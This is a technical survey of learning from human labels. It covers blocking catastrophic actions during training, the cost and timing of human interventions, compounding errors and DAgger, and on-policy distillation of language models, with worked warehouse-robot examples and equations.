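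The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence against penalties because the learning method limited every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty couldn't be made large enough to outweigh the game's other rewards.

An agent that learns from penalties has to make mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a simplified version of Pong in which the paddle had a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an agent that was penalised for speeding performed almost as well as one that a program had blocked from speeding, but the penalised agent's total return over training was about five times worse.

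### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

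The human time needed to train a Blocker rises steeply as the agent improves. Once the Pong agent had learnt to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples of such attempts at that rate would take 110 days. Careful agents are therefore the hardest to build a Blocker for, although they may still need one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

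Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person only when the agent nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation, roughly as guidance queries do. They also suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while somebody is there to block them. Neither suggestion helps if the task moves too fast for a person to react and nobody can slow it down.

### Harms that need foresight

The Atari catastrophes were also easy to stop, because Saunders and colleagues chose only harms that a player could avert at the last moment. The person watching therefore needed no skill at the game. By contrast, the mistake that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which can brake just before an obstacle if it is moving slowly. If it is moving fast, a labeller has to object to its speed before the collision becomes unavoidable.

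To block dangerous actions, the labeller has to judge an action's long-run value as well as its immediate result. Abel and colleagues show how accurate those judgements need to be. Suppose the labeller's estimate of every action value is wrong by at most $\beta$. The labeller allows any action whose estimated value is within $2\beta$ of the highest estimate, and blocks the rest. This never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and a rival's is at most $\beta$ too high, so its estimate can't be more than $2\beta$ below the rival's. By similar reasoning, any allowed action is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best.

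For the warehouse robot, clearing the corridor is worth 13 more than crossing the stairwell. The labeller is certain to block the crossing if every estimate is off by less than 3.25, a quarter of that difference. Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action followed by optimal ones. Over a series of permitted mistakes, the agent could lose more than $4\beta$.

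### Can the labeller ever stop?

Small risks add up if the danger never goes away. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore studies the product of these probabilities, which is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

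Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent either has to constantly ask for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor it asks would never cause one.

They also found conditions under which the agent can ask less and less. The mentor's policy must come from a family of policies that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and similar situations must have similar safe actions. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the similarity condition is

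$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In words, using the mentor's answer for situation $x'$ in situation $x$ adds a risk no greater than a constant, $L$, times the distance between the two situations. Under these conditions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero over time. The agent may still inherit the mentor's risk of catastrophe. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for an imitator that asks for a limited number of demonstrations. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control stays unlikely with the imitator in control.

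In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. They proved that the average shortfall from the mentor's reward goes to zero, though possibly very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, their upper bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it would be little use for deciding how long to train a real robot.

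### Blocking on real robots

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested automatic blocking on a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard. Their system estimates the risk that each proposed action will lead to a violation, and how uncertain that estimate is. If either figure is too high, a separate recovery policy moves the robot somewhere safer. The researchers trained this policy on 200 recoveries in which a person steered the robot away from trouble.

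They ran each method in three training sessions of three hours. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Unsafe events during training | Success rate of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking (two RL methods) | 49 and 56 | 61% and 71% |
| Penalties only | 37 | 70% |
| Earlier method, blocking on predicted risk | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, blocking on predicted risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, blocking on risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

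Blocking uncertain actions as well as risky ones halved the number of unsafe events. This supports the idea behind guidance queries, that an agent should be stopped in unfamiliar situations even if nothing looks wrong. The final policy also succeeded more often, so blocking did not prevent the robot from learning the task.

But fifteen unsafe events still occurred, and Shithil and Liu do not guarantee that there will be none. The count excludes the failures they collected beforehand to train and calibrate the system. The system recognised 82 per cent of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent when they changed the cable layout or added distracting objects.

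### How people intervene in practice

In recent experiments, human supervisors fell far short of Frye and Feige's perfect labeller. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm over 24 training runs. On average, the robot's action when people stepped in was hardly worse than its actions when they left it alone. People tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. Their corrections were also often poor.

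People's reasons for intervening affect any classifier trained on their decisions. If they step in because a robot is stuck, the classifier may learn to recognise slow progress instead of danger. If they leave the robot alone, that may only mean things seem to be going well. Saunders and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the person block only catastrophes.

Human supervisors can also intervene too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that supervisors in driving simulations sometimes failed to react in time, or saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Sometimes they took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because supervisors come to trust it.

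Showing people what the agent is about to do can give them more time to stop it. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students with driving licences saw the agent's predicted path on a screen and were told to step in only if it looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted. This display is close to Frye and Feige's video forecast, but it helps only if the prediction is right.

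*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions had a large effect on how well training went in its robot experiments. Letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than guiding it frequently. The paper's procedure calls for a complete human demonstration only after five failed attempts in a row. Rules for preventing harm may therefore need to be separate from rules for helping a robot that is merely struggling.

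Supervision is also tiring, and Liu et al. (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely people can train robots this way. Some researchers try to learn more from each intervention. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats an operator's interventions as preferences about how the robot should behave, and needed less human effort on three tasks with a real robot arm. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on a real vehicle by assigning a high value to the human driver's action and a low value to the action it replaced.

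*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by letting a learned agent decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. A person remains as a backup but may have little to do for long periods and, if Zhu and colleagues are right about trust, may react slowly when something goes wrong.

### A checklist for safe training

Labels make training safer than trial and error in all these experiments, but the stronger claim that training will cause no serious harm requires all of the following:

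- **Every dangerous action gets checked before the robot carries it out.** This includes exploratory actions and actions in places the robot already knows.
- **The labeller can recognise the danger early enough.** For a fast car, that means well before the obstacle is close.
- **The robot can wait for an answer.** A robot arm can usually stop. A car on a motorway can't.
- **There is a safe alternative.** Blocking an action is no help if every remaining action is also dangerous.
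- **Situations that the robot treats as familiar share the same dangers.** Otherwise it will stop asking too soon.
- **Labellers know what they are supposed to stop.** They should record danger separately from slow progress, and say when they reacted late.
- **Automatic blocking stays on while the policy is learning.** Somebody also has to keep testing it on the policy's latest behaviour, since old test results can stop being valid.
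- **People can supervise for as long as it takes to see the rare dangers.** If they can't, the robot needs a simulator, a narrower task or a prior model of what could go wrong.

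## When the policy reaches situations nobody labelled

In behaviour cloning, a policy learns from situations the labeller reached. Once it acts for itself, its own actions determine where it goes, so one wrong action can take it somewhere the labeller never went. Suppose the warehouse robot drives down the middle of the corridor in every demonstration. If the trained robot drifts until it touches a shelf, it has no labelled example of that position, so its next action is little better than a guess. A bad guess takes it even further from the labelled examples, and researchers call this build-up of mistakes compounding error.

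Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed the problem in two video games. In Super Mario Bros., they trained a policy to copy a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner had never been in. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer round a track floating in space. More demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

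### How one error becomes many

Suppose a policy has a chance $\epsilon$ of making an error at each step while it is still on the labeller's path, and the task lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case it never finds its way back, so every step after the first error is also a mistake. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it leads to $T-t+1$ mistakes. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum to explain the problem:

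$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} = T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\right)}{\epsilon}.$$

With an error chance of $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.9. If the policy repaired each error at once, it would be $T\epsilon$, or 0.1. For 200 steps, the figures are 18.8 and 0.2. Without such repair, the expected number is close to $\epsilon T^2/2$ as long as $T\epsilon$ is small, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of mistakes.

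These mistakes are concentrated in a few runs. About 90 per cent of the 100-step runs contain no mistakes, and the rest contain about 51 each.

Ross and Bagnell had earlier proved that if the penalty per step is at most 1, a cloned policy's total penalty over $T$ steps exceeds the labeller's by at most $T^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate on states the labeller visits. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a version for discounted tasks, in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the task length, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. It also gives an example with three states, two of which the agent can never leave, showing that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

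### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The designer trains a first policy on the labeller's demonstrations.
2. The policy performs the task, and the designer records every situation it reaches.
3. The labeller marks the right action in each of those situations.
4. The designer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
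5. The designer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that performs best in a final check.

If the warehouse robot ends up against a shelf, the labeller can now mark the correct action as "back away and straighten up", and the next policy will have that example in its training data.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300, while the cloned policy's distance stopped improving even as the planner supplied more demonstrations. DAgger's policies had learned to free Mario when he got stuck because he had got stuck in earlier rounds.

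DAgger helped less when Ross and colleagues applied it to reading handwritten words. Their program used its guess at one letter to help it read the next. DAgger raised the share of letters it read correctly from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the program's input for the next letter, so DAgger has less to correct.

The theoretical guarantee depends on how much loss a single error can cause. Let $u$ be the largest loss from one wrong action if the labeller takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner makes errors at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the labeller can always get back on course within five steps, and each step off course adds a loss of 1, the expected loss in the 100-step example is at most 0.5. When an error ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound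 is again quadratic in $T$.

The $\epsilon$ in this guarantee is also harder to keep low, because it covers every situation the learner gets into, including odd ones that a good driver never meets. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the guarantee assumes the policy can achieve a low error rate in those situations, and does not ensure good performance from limited data.

### Letting a person take over

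DAgger lets an unfinished policy act, and the labeller usually marks the right action only afterwards. Unless somebody blocks dangerous actions, this brings back some of the dangerous trials that learning from labels was supposed to avoid.

The original method lets the labeller share control in the early rounds. At each step, the system takes the labeller's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's with probability $1-\beta$, and the designer lowers $\beta$ from round to round. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this works badly with human labellers. A driver whose steering works only some of the time perceives something like a delay and may overcorrect. If $\beta$ is 0, steering has no effect, so the driver gets no feedback from the car. In both cases the labels may get worse.

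In human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until a person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over completely, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries become new labels.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car, with simulated parked cars as obstacles. They cloned a first policy from 10,000 labels and then ran five further rounds of about 2,000 labels each.

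| Method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that this test was too small to establish a statistical difference. In a larger set of simulations, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in its later rounds, when the person had less control.

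The interventions can also show where the finished policy is likely to fail. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same labels and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold from the uncertainty recorded when the person took over, using only the last quarter of these interventions. In simulation, policies that started in situations above the threshold collided 12 times as often as those that started below it.

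HG-DAgger limits harm only if the person notices danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people can't react quickly. It also collects no labels for errors that the person lets pass. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, consider human takeover unreliable because people decide inconsistently when to step in. They propose switching control whenever the value of the learner's action is more than a set amount below that of the expert's, but somebody has to know or estimate those values. Other methods let the robot request help when its networks disagree or when it expects to fail. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) finds that the timing of these handovers affects both the quality of the corrections and how much the policy improves.

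### When does asking the labeller help?

Rajaraman and colleagues showed that in the worst case DAgger is no better than behaviour cloning, even though it had seemed to replace quadratic growth with linear growth. If there are $|S|$ possible situations and $N$ demonstrations, cloning falls short of the labeller's return by at most roughly $|S|T^2/N$. On the hardest tasks, a learner that instead acts for $N$ runs, and can query the labeller for the right action at every step, can do no better, because some situations will not come up in any of those runs. If the learner meets one later, it has no data on what the labeller would do there or where its own actions lead.

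Many tasks are easier than this. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three cases. If the labeller can recover from any error in one step, cloning's cost can still grow quadratically, because the demonstrations may not show how. If recovery takes $k$ steps, DAgger's extra cost grows as $kT\epsilon$. If nobody can recover, the cost can grow quadratically under any method. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that DAgger also needs fewer labelled runs than cloning when errors are recoverable. In a 100-step task where no single error adds more than 5 to the total cost, cloning needs about 20 times as many, ignoring constants.

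In the warehouse, DAgger can therefore teach the robot to steer away from a shelf, but labelling a fall down the stairwell afterwards cannot undo it. DAgger helps least with irreversible errors like this, which matter most for safety.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, defended cloning from another direction. They proved that the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't have to grow with task length at all, provided that four conditions hold:

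- The learner can represent the labeller's policy exactly.
- It uses the same parameters at every step instead of learning a separate rule for each one.
- It trains on the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for behaviour cloning.
- The total reward for a run has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for completing the task.

If the labeller always takes the same action in the same situation, the shortfall is then at most about $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the maximum total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows linearly with $T$, and so does the shortfall. Under the same conditions, asking the labeller during training does not help in general, although it can help on particular tasks.

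This result is compatible with the worked example, which fixed the error rate per step, so that a longer run was more likely to contain an error. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more labels, and when the steps share parameters, all of those labels help train the same rule. The chance that a run ever departs from the labeller's path then need not rise with its length. A departure can lose at most the total reward, however early it happens.

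Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, the shortfall as a share of the possible reward did not grow as tasks got longer, and in the Atari game it fell slightly.

Robots often fail the first condition, because a policy choosing a steering angle will always be slightly off, whereas one choosing between "deliver" and "clear" can match the labeller exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with task length. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away by themselves, and the expert is smooth and predictable.

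The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but whose actions would destabilise the other. A learner that closely matches the demonstrations will therefore destabilise at least one of the systems. If an error grows by 10 per cent at each step, for instance, it is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. In a simulation based on this idea, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

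The result applies to policies that are smooth, have at most a fixed amount of randomness, and learn only from demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations does not help. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest more complicated policies, such as ones that carry out several predicted actions before observing the system again, or diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise. Plain cloning can also work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from the expert's runs can avoid exponential growth in error in every case.

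| Setting | What stays fixed as the task gets longer | Growth of the shortfall with length $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no recovery from errors | Error rate per step | $T^2$ |
| DAgger, one error costs at most $u$ | Error rate in the learner's own situations | $uT$ |
| Either method, hardest tasks (Rajaraman and colleagues) | Number of runs | $T^2$ |
| Cloning under the four conditions (Foster and colleagues) | Number of demonstrations | None |
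| The same, with a reward at every step | Number of demonstrations | $T$ |
| Smooth cloning of continuous actions, hardest tasks (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Error on the demonstrations | Exponential |

### Are compounding errors to blame when robots fail?

Many recent robot policies predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before checking the camera again. This makes them slower to react, yet it often raises their success rate. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tests another explanation, that human demonstrators rely on memory the robot lacks.

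A person may pause before picking up a table leg and remember how long the pause has lasted. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames can't distinguish a pause that has just begun from one that should be over, so it may wait forever. It is more likely to get past the pause if it chooses several actions at a time and carries them all out before choosing again.

Zeng and colleagues compared policies that carried out between one and 15 actions at a time. When they trained on human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. When they trained on a scripted expert that used only what the policy could see, carrying out one action at a time worked best in all four simulated tasks. They then added hidden plans and pauses to the scripted expert on a furniture-assembly task, and carrying out several actions at a time was again better.

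They used the same assembly task to test compounding errors directly. Starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations, they ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, each adding 40 corrections. If compounding errors were the main reason to carry out several actions between observations, the corrections should have made observing more often much more successful. The best number of actions between observations moved only slightly towards one for the scripted expert without memory, and did not noticeably change for the expert with memory. The corrections reduced missed insertions and similar failures, but the robot still kept aligning the leg without inserting it, probably because the corrections also depended on memory.

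Compounding errors mattered more when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the expert without memory did best when it carried out four actions at a time. Zeng and colleagues report that Zhang and others had found a benefit from long action sequences even without hidden memory, and suggest that limited data may explain the difference. Their own HG-DAgger test covered only one simulated task, so it does not rule out a larger role for compounding errors elsewhere.

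Giving the policy a longer memory solved more of the problem. With 16 to 20 frames of memory instead of two, policies trained on human demonstrations of the assembly task did best when they took a new observation after every one or two actions. On two real-robot tasks, increasing the memory from two frames to eight raised the success rate and reduced the best number of actions between observations from eight to two.

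### Teachers that label a student's text

Language models have the same problem when they learn to copy text. In distillation, a smaller or weaker student model learns from a teacher model, usually by behaviour cloning on text the teacher wrote. In use, however, the student has to continue its own text, which may already contain a mistake. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher score the result, as the textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

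For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the two methods minimise

$$L_{\text{clone}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{teacher}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The important difference is that cloning averages over responses $y$ written by the teacher, while on-policy distillation averages over responses written by the student. DAgger similarly collects labels in situations the learner has reached. The teacher can give a probability for every token, so each response provides a lot of information. Mistakes in a practice answer are harmless, but a student that acts in a live environment can still do damage while it trains.

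Developers usually begin with some cloning. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including 2025 work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, typically started with students that already had supervised training. Kelly and colleagues did the same with their car, because an untrained driver mostly reaches situations that a competent one will never face.

On-policy distillation often does better than cloning, but two papers from June 2026 explain this differently. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) think the main reason is that a student often can't represent its teacher. They first made teachers that the students could represent, by applying reinforcement learning to the students' base models. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, cloning then matched the teacher, and on-policy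 distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. This agrees with the theory of Foster and colleagues.

Cloning fell well short when the teacher was a much stronger model or, in the puzzle, a set of correct solutions from outside the model family. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the whole response counts as a single action, so errors over many steps can't be the cause. The teacher may rarely write the kind of solution the student can learn. Its demonstrations then contain few useful examples, but it can still be used to identify good answers from the student.

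*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) supports the same idea with much smaller networks. A learner that can query the expert in situations it reaches itself may match the expert's return by learning which actions have equal value, without copying the expert's arbitrary choices between them. This can take a smaller network than copying the whole policy.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, object that on-policy distillation has also beaten cloning when teacher and student had the same architecture. They attribute this to noise in the teacher. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. If $\eta$ is 0.2, only about one 31-step demonstration in a thousand contains no noise. The number of demonstrations needed to match the good policy from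 demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with their length, by a factor of $1/(1-\eta)$ for every additional step. If the teacher instead labels the student's own steps and the student knows what the noise is like, the number of runs needed grows no faster than the square of their length.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training models to find the remainder when the sum of 31 numbers is divided by 7, and to solve school mathematics problems. Their version of on-policy distillation did about as well as cloning when the teacher was clean, and much better when the teacher was noisy. Both explanations may be right, since a teacher can be both noisy and too complex for its student to copy.

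Labels on the student's text can be poor too. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes earlier findings that a teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer, and that training becomes unstable at later tokens first. One explanation is that the student has by then produced text the teacher can't continue well. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this on agents by letting the teacher take over late in a task, in the situations where it disagreed most with the student. The teacher could still finish the task, and it did better than the student from the same situations in every environment tested. So a teacher may be able to recover even though its token-by-token scores do not teach the student to do so.

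*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) tries to improve the labels by weighting each teacher action by its advantage under the student's current policy. For instance, advice to clear the corridor would get little weight until the warehouse robot had learned to deliver parcels. This approach needs a reward at the end of the task, so it is not pure imitation.

Teachers that answer in words can also make mistakes. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a teacher reads the failed attempts of a web-browsing agent and supplies corrections. It may place the original mistake too late in the run, or refer to a page the agent never saw. Suppose a cloned agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks. The teacher places the mistake too late in 20 per cent of those failures, and can't complete the task in 10 per cent of the cases where it places the mistake early enough. The paper's upper limit on the retrained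 agent's failure rate is then 12 per cent, plus whatever the agent loses by copying the corrections imperfectly.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning on demonstrations can also make a model forget earlier skills. But this forgetting can happen without errors compounding.

### Recognising the problem in practice

The typical sign of compounding errors is a policy that agrees with nearly all the held-out labels but fails in long runs. The designer keeps these labels out of training to use as a test. They usually come from the labeller's own runs, so they measure the error rate only in situations the labeller reached. A policy that agrees with 99.9 per cent of them has the same error rate as the worked example, in which about one 100-step run in ten went wrong. The test also does not show whether the policy can recover from a mistake.

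A designer can check how well a policy handles unlabelled situations by running it, in a simulator if errors would be dangerous, and asking the labeller to mark the right action in the situations it reaches. If the policy agrees with the labeller much less often there than on the held-out labels, it needs examples of recovery, which DAgger or human takeover can supply. Starting some runs slightly off course also shows whether the policy returns to the path or drifts further away.

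If the policy's agreement with the labeller remains high and the runs still fail, more corrections of the same kind may not help. A few rare errors may be impossible to undo, in which case the average agreement understates their importance. Repeated or stalled movements suggest that the labeller was using memory the policy doesn't have. The policy may also be copying the labeller faithfully, in which case the labels are at fault.

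## Finding out whether the policy is short-sighted

Suppose the trained warehouse robot delivers the one parcel within reach and never opens the corridor. The training objective may be at fault, if it gives an action no credit for later results. The labeller may also have failed to foresee those results.

Myopic optimisation means training each action only on the feedback for that action, as behaviour cloning and TAMER do. It can still produce a far-sighted robot. If the labeller knows about the three deliveries beyond the corridor and writes "clear the corridor", a robot trained by behaviour cloning clears it, because the labeller has already counted the rewards from those deliveries. If the labeller looks only one step ahead, the same training produces a robot that makes a single delivery.

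A labeller who scores actions, rather than telling the robot which action to take, can be near-sighted or far-sighted. A near-sighted labeller scores each action by its immediate reward. A far-sighted labeller scores it by the total reward still to come if the robot carries on sensibly.

| What the labeller scores | Robot picks the highest single score | Robot picks the highest sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
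| The immediate result | Delivers (1 against 0) | Clears (3 against 1) |
| Everything that should follow | Clears (3 against 1) | Clears (9 against 1) |

A robot that adds up scores can make up for a near-sighted labeller if it opens the corridor at some point during training. But if the labeller also looks ahead, the robot counts the same deliveries several times. Clearing the corridor scores 3, and the three deliveries then score 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 9. This does no harm here, but it would if the robot could reach its charging point in either one step or three, and the labeller gave 1 to every step that led there. The short route would earn 1 and the long route 3, so the robot would take the long route.

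### What a labeller's judgement guarantees

A policy that follows a labeller's judgement can do better than the labeller would. To show why, let $\pi$ be the labeller's own policy and $\pi'$ the new one. If nothing is random, taking action $a_t$ and then going back to the labeller's policy earns $r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$. The advantage of the action is therefore

$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t).$$

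Now add up the advantages of all the actions the new policy takes, from the start to the end of the task at step $T$. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The value at the end is 0, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - V^{\pi}(s_0).$$

The right-hand side is the new policy's return minus the labeller's. If actions or their results are random, the same holds on average:

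$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This is the performance difference lemma. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves it for discounted tasks, where the advantage at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives it one step at a time and also gives the version for fixed-length tasks.

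Suppose a labeller always delivers at the start point out of habit, but would make all three deliveries if the corridor were open. The labeller's return is 1. Clearing has an advantage of 2, and each delivery after that has an advantage of 0 because the labeller would have done the same. These advantages sum to 2, which is the difference between the return of 3 from clearing first and the labeller's return of 1.

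In any situation, the labeller's own choice has an average advantage of 0, so the highest advantage available is at least 0. If a policy takes the highest-advantage action at every step, its advantages sum to at least 0, so it does at least as well as the labeller. It requires no further long-run optimisation, because each advantage already includes the labeller's estimate of what follows.

The programmed labeller of Frye and Feige judges in this way, preferring whichever action has the higher advantage under the labeller's own policy.

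The sum of advantages covers the situations the new policy reaches, so the labeller's judgement has to be right in those situations too. Recent work on imitation uses the lemma similarly. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies it to an expert and a learner that writes programs over several turns, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* applies it to learners that can query an expert. In both, the learner's shortfall depends on how much worse its actions are than the expert's in the situations the learner reaches, as measured by the expert's value function.

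Kakade and Langford note that if estimates of the old policy's values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, a policy built on them can be worse than the old one by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. That is 18 times the error at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 198 times at 0.99. They propose that the agent instead follow the new policy with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old one otherwise. This guarantees some improvement as long as the new actions have a positive average advantage in the situations the old policy visits, even if a few of them are mistakes.

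The guaranteed steps are tiny, though. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, rewards and values both lie between 0 and 1, and the average advantage is 0.2. The recommended $\alpha$ and the guaranteed gain are then both 0.005.

### One round of improvement may not be enough

A policy that does at least as well as the labeller can still do badly if the labeller's plan is poor. For example, a labeller might plan to deliver at the start point and to leave the robot idle if the corridor were open. Under that plan, clearing is worth 0, so the labeller correctly judges that delivering is better. The best policy by these judgements differs from the labeller's only inside the corridor, where it delivers instead of idling. The robot never enters the corridor under this policy, so the return is still 1.

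A second round fixes this. With the improved policy as the new baseline, an open corridor is worth 3, so clearing the corridor is also worth 3, and the robot clears it. But someone has to judge the actions again against the new baseline. A labeller who still judges by the old plan will keep preferring the single delivery.

In Frye and Feige's garden gridworld, an agent waters dry plants. Their programmed labeller preferred to walk clockwise round the garden, which is a good routine for a robot that works indefinitely but a poor one for runs of ten steps. The labeller's policy produced about two waterings per run, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning produced more than five.

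*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) treats imitation as a single approximate round of policy improvement that starts from the expert. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) worked out how far one round can fall short of the best policy. They gave the learner an estimate of the best achievable value of each situation. If the estimate is perfect, choosing the best action one step ahead is optimal. If it is off by $\varepsilon$, in some tasks the one-step choice falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

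Looking $k$ steps ahead before relying on the estimate reduces the shortfall to at most the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\varepsilon.$$

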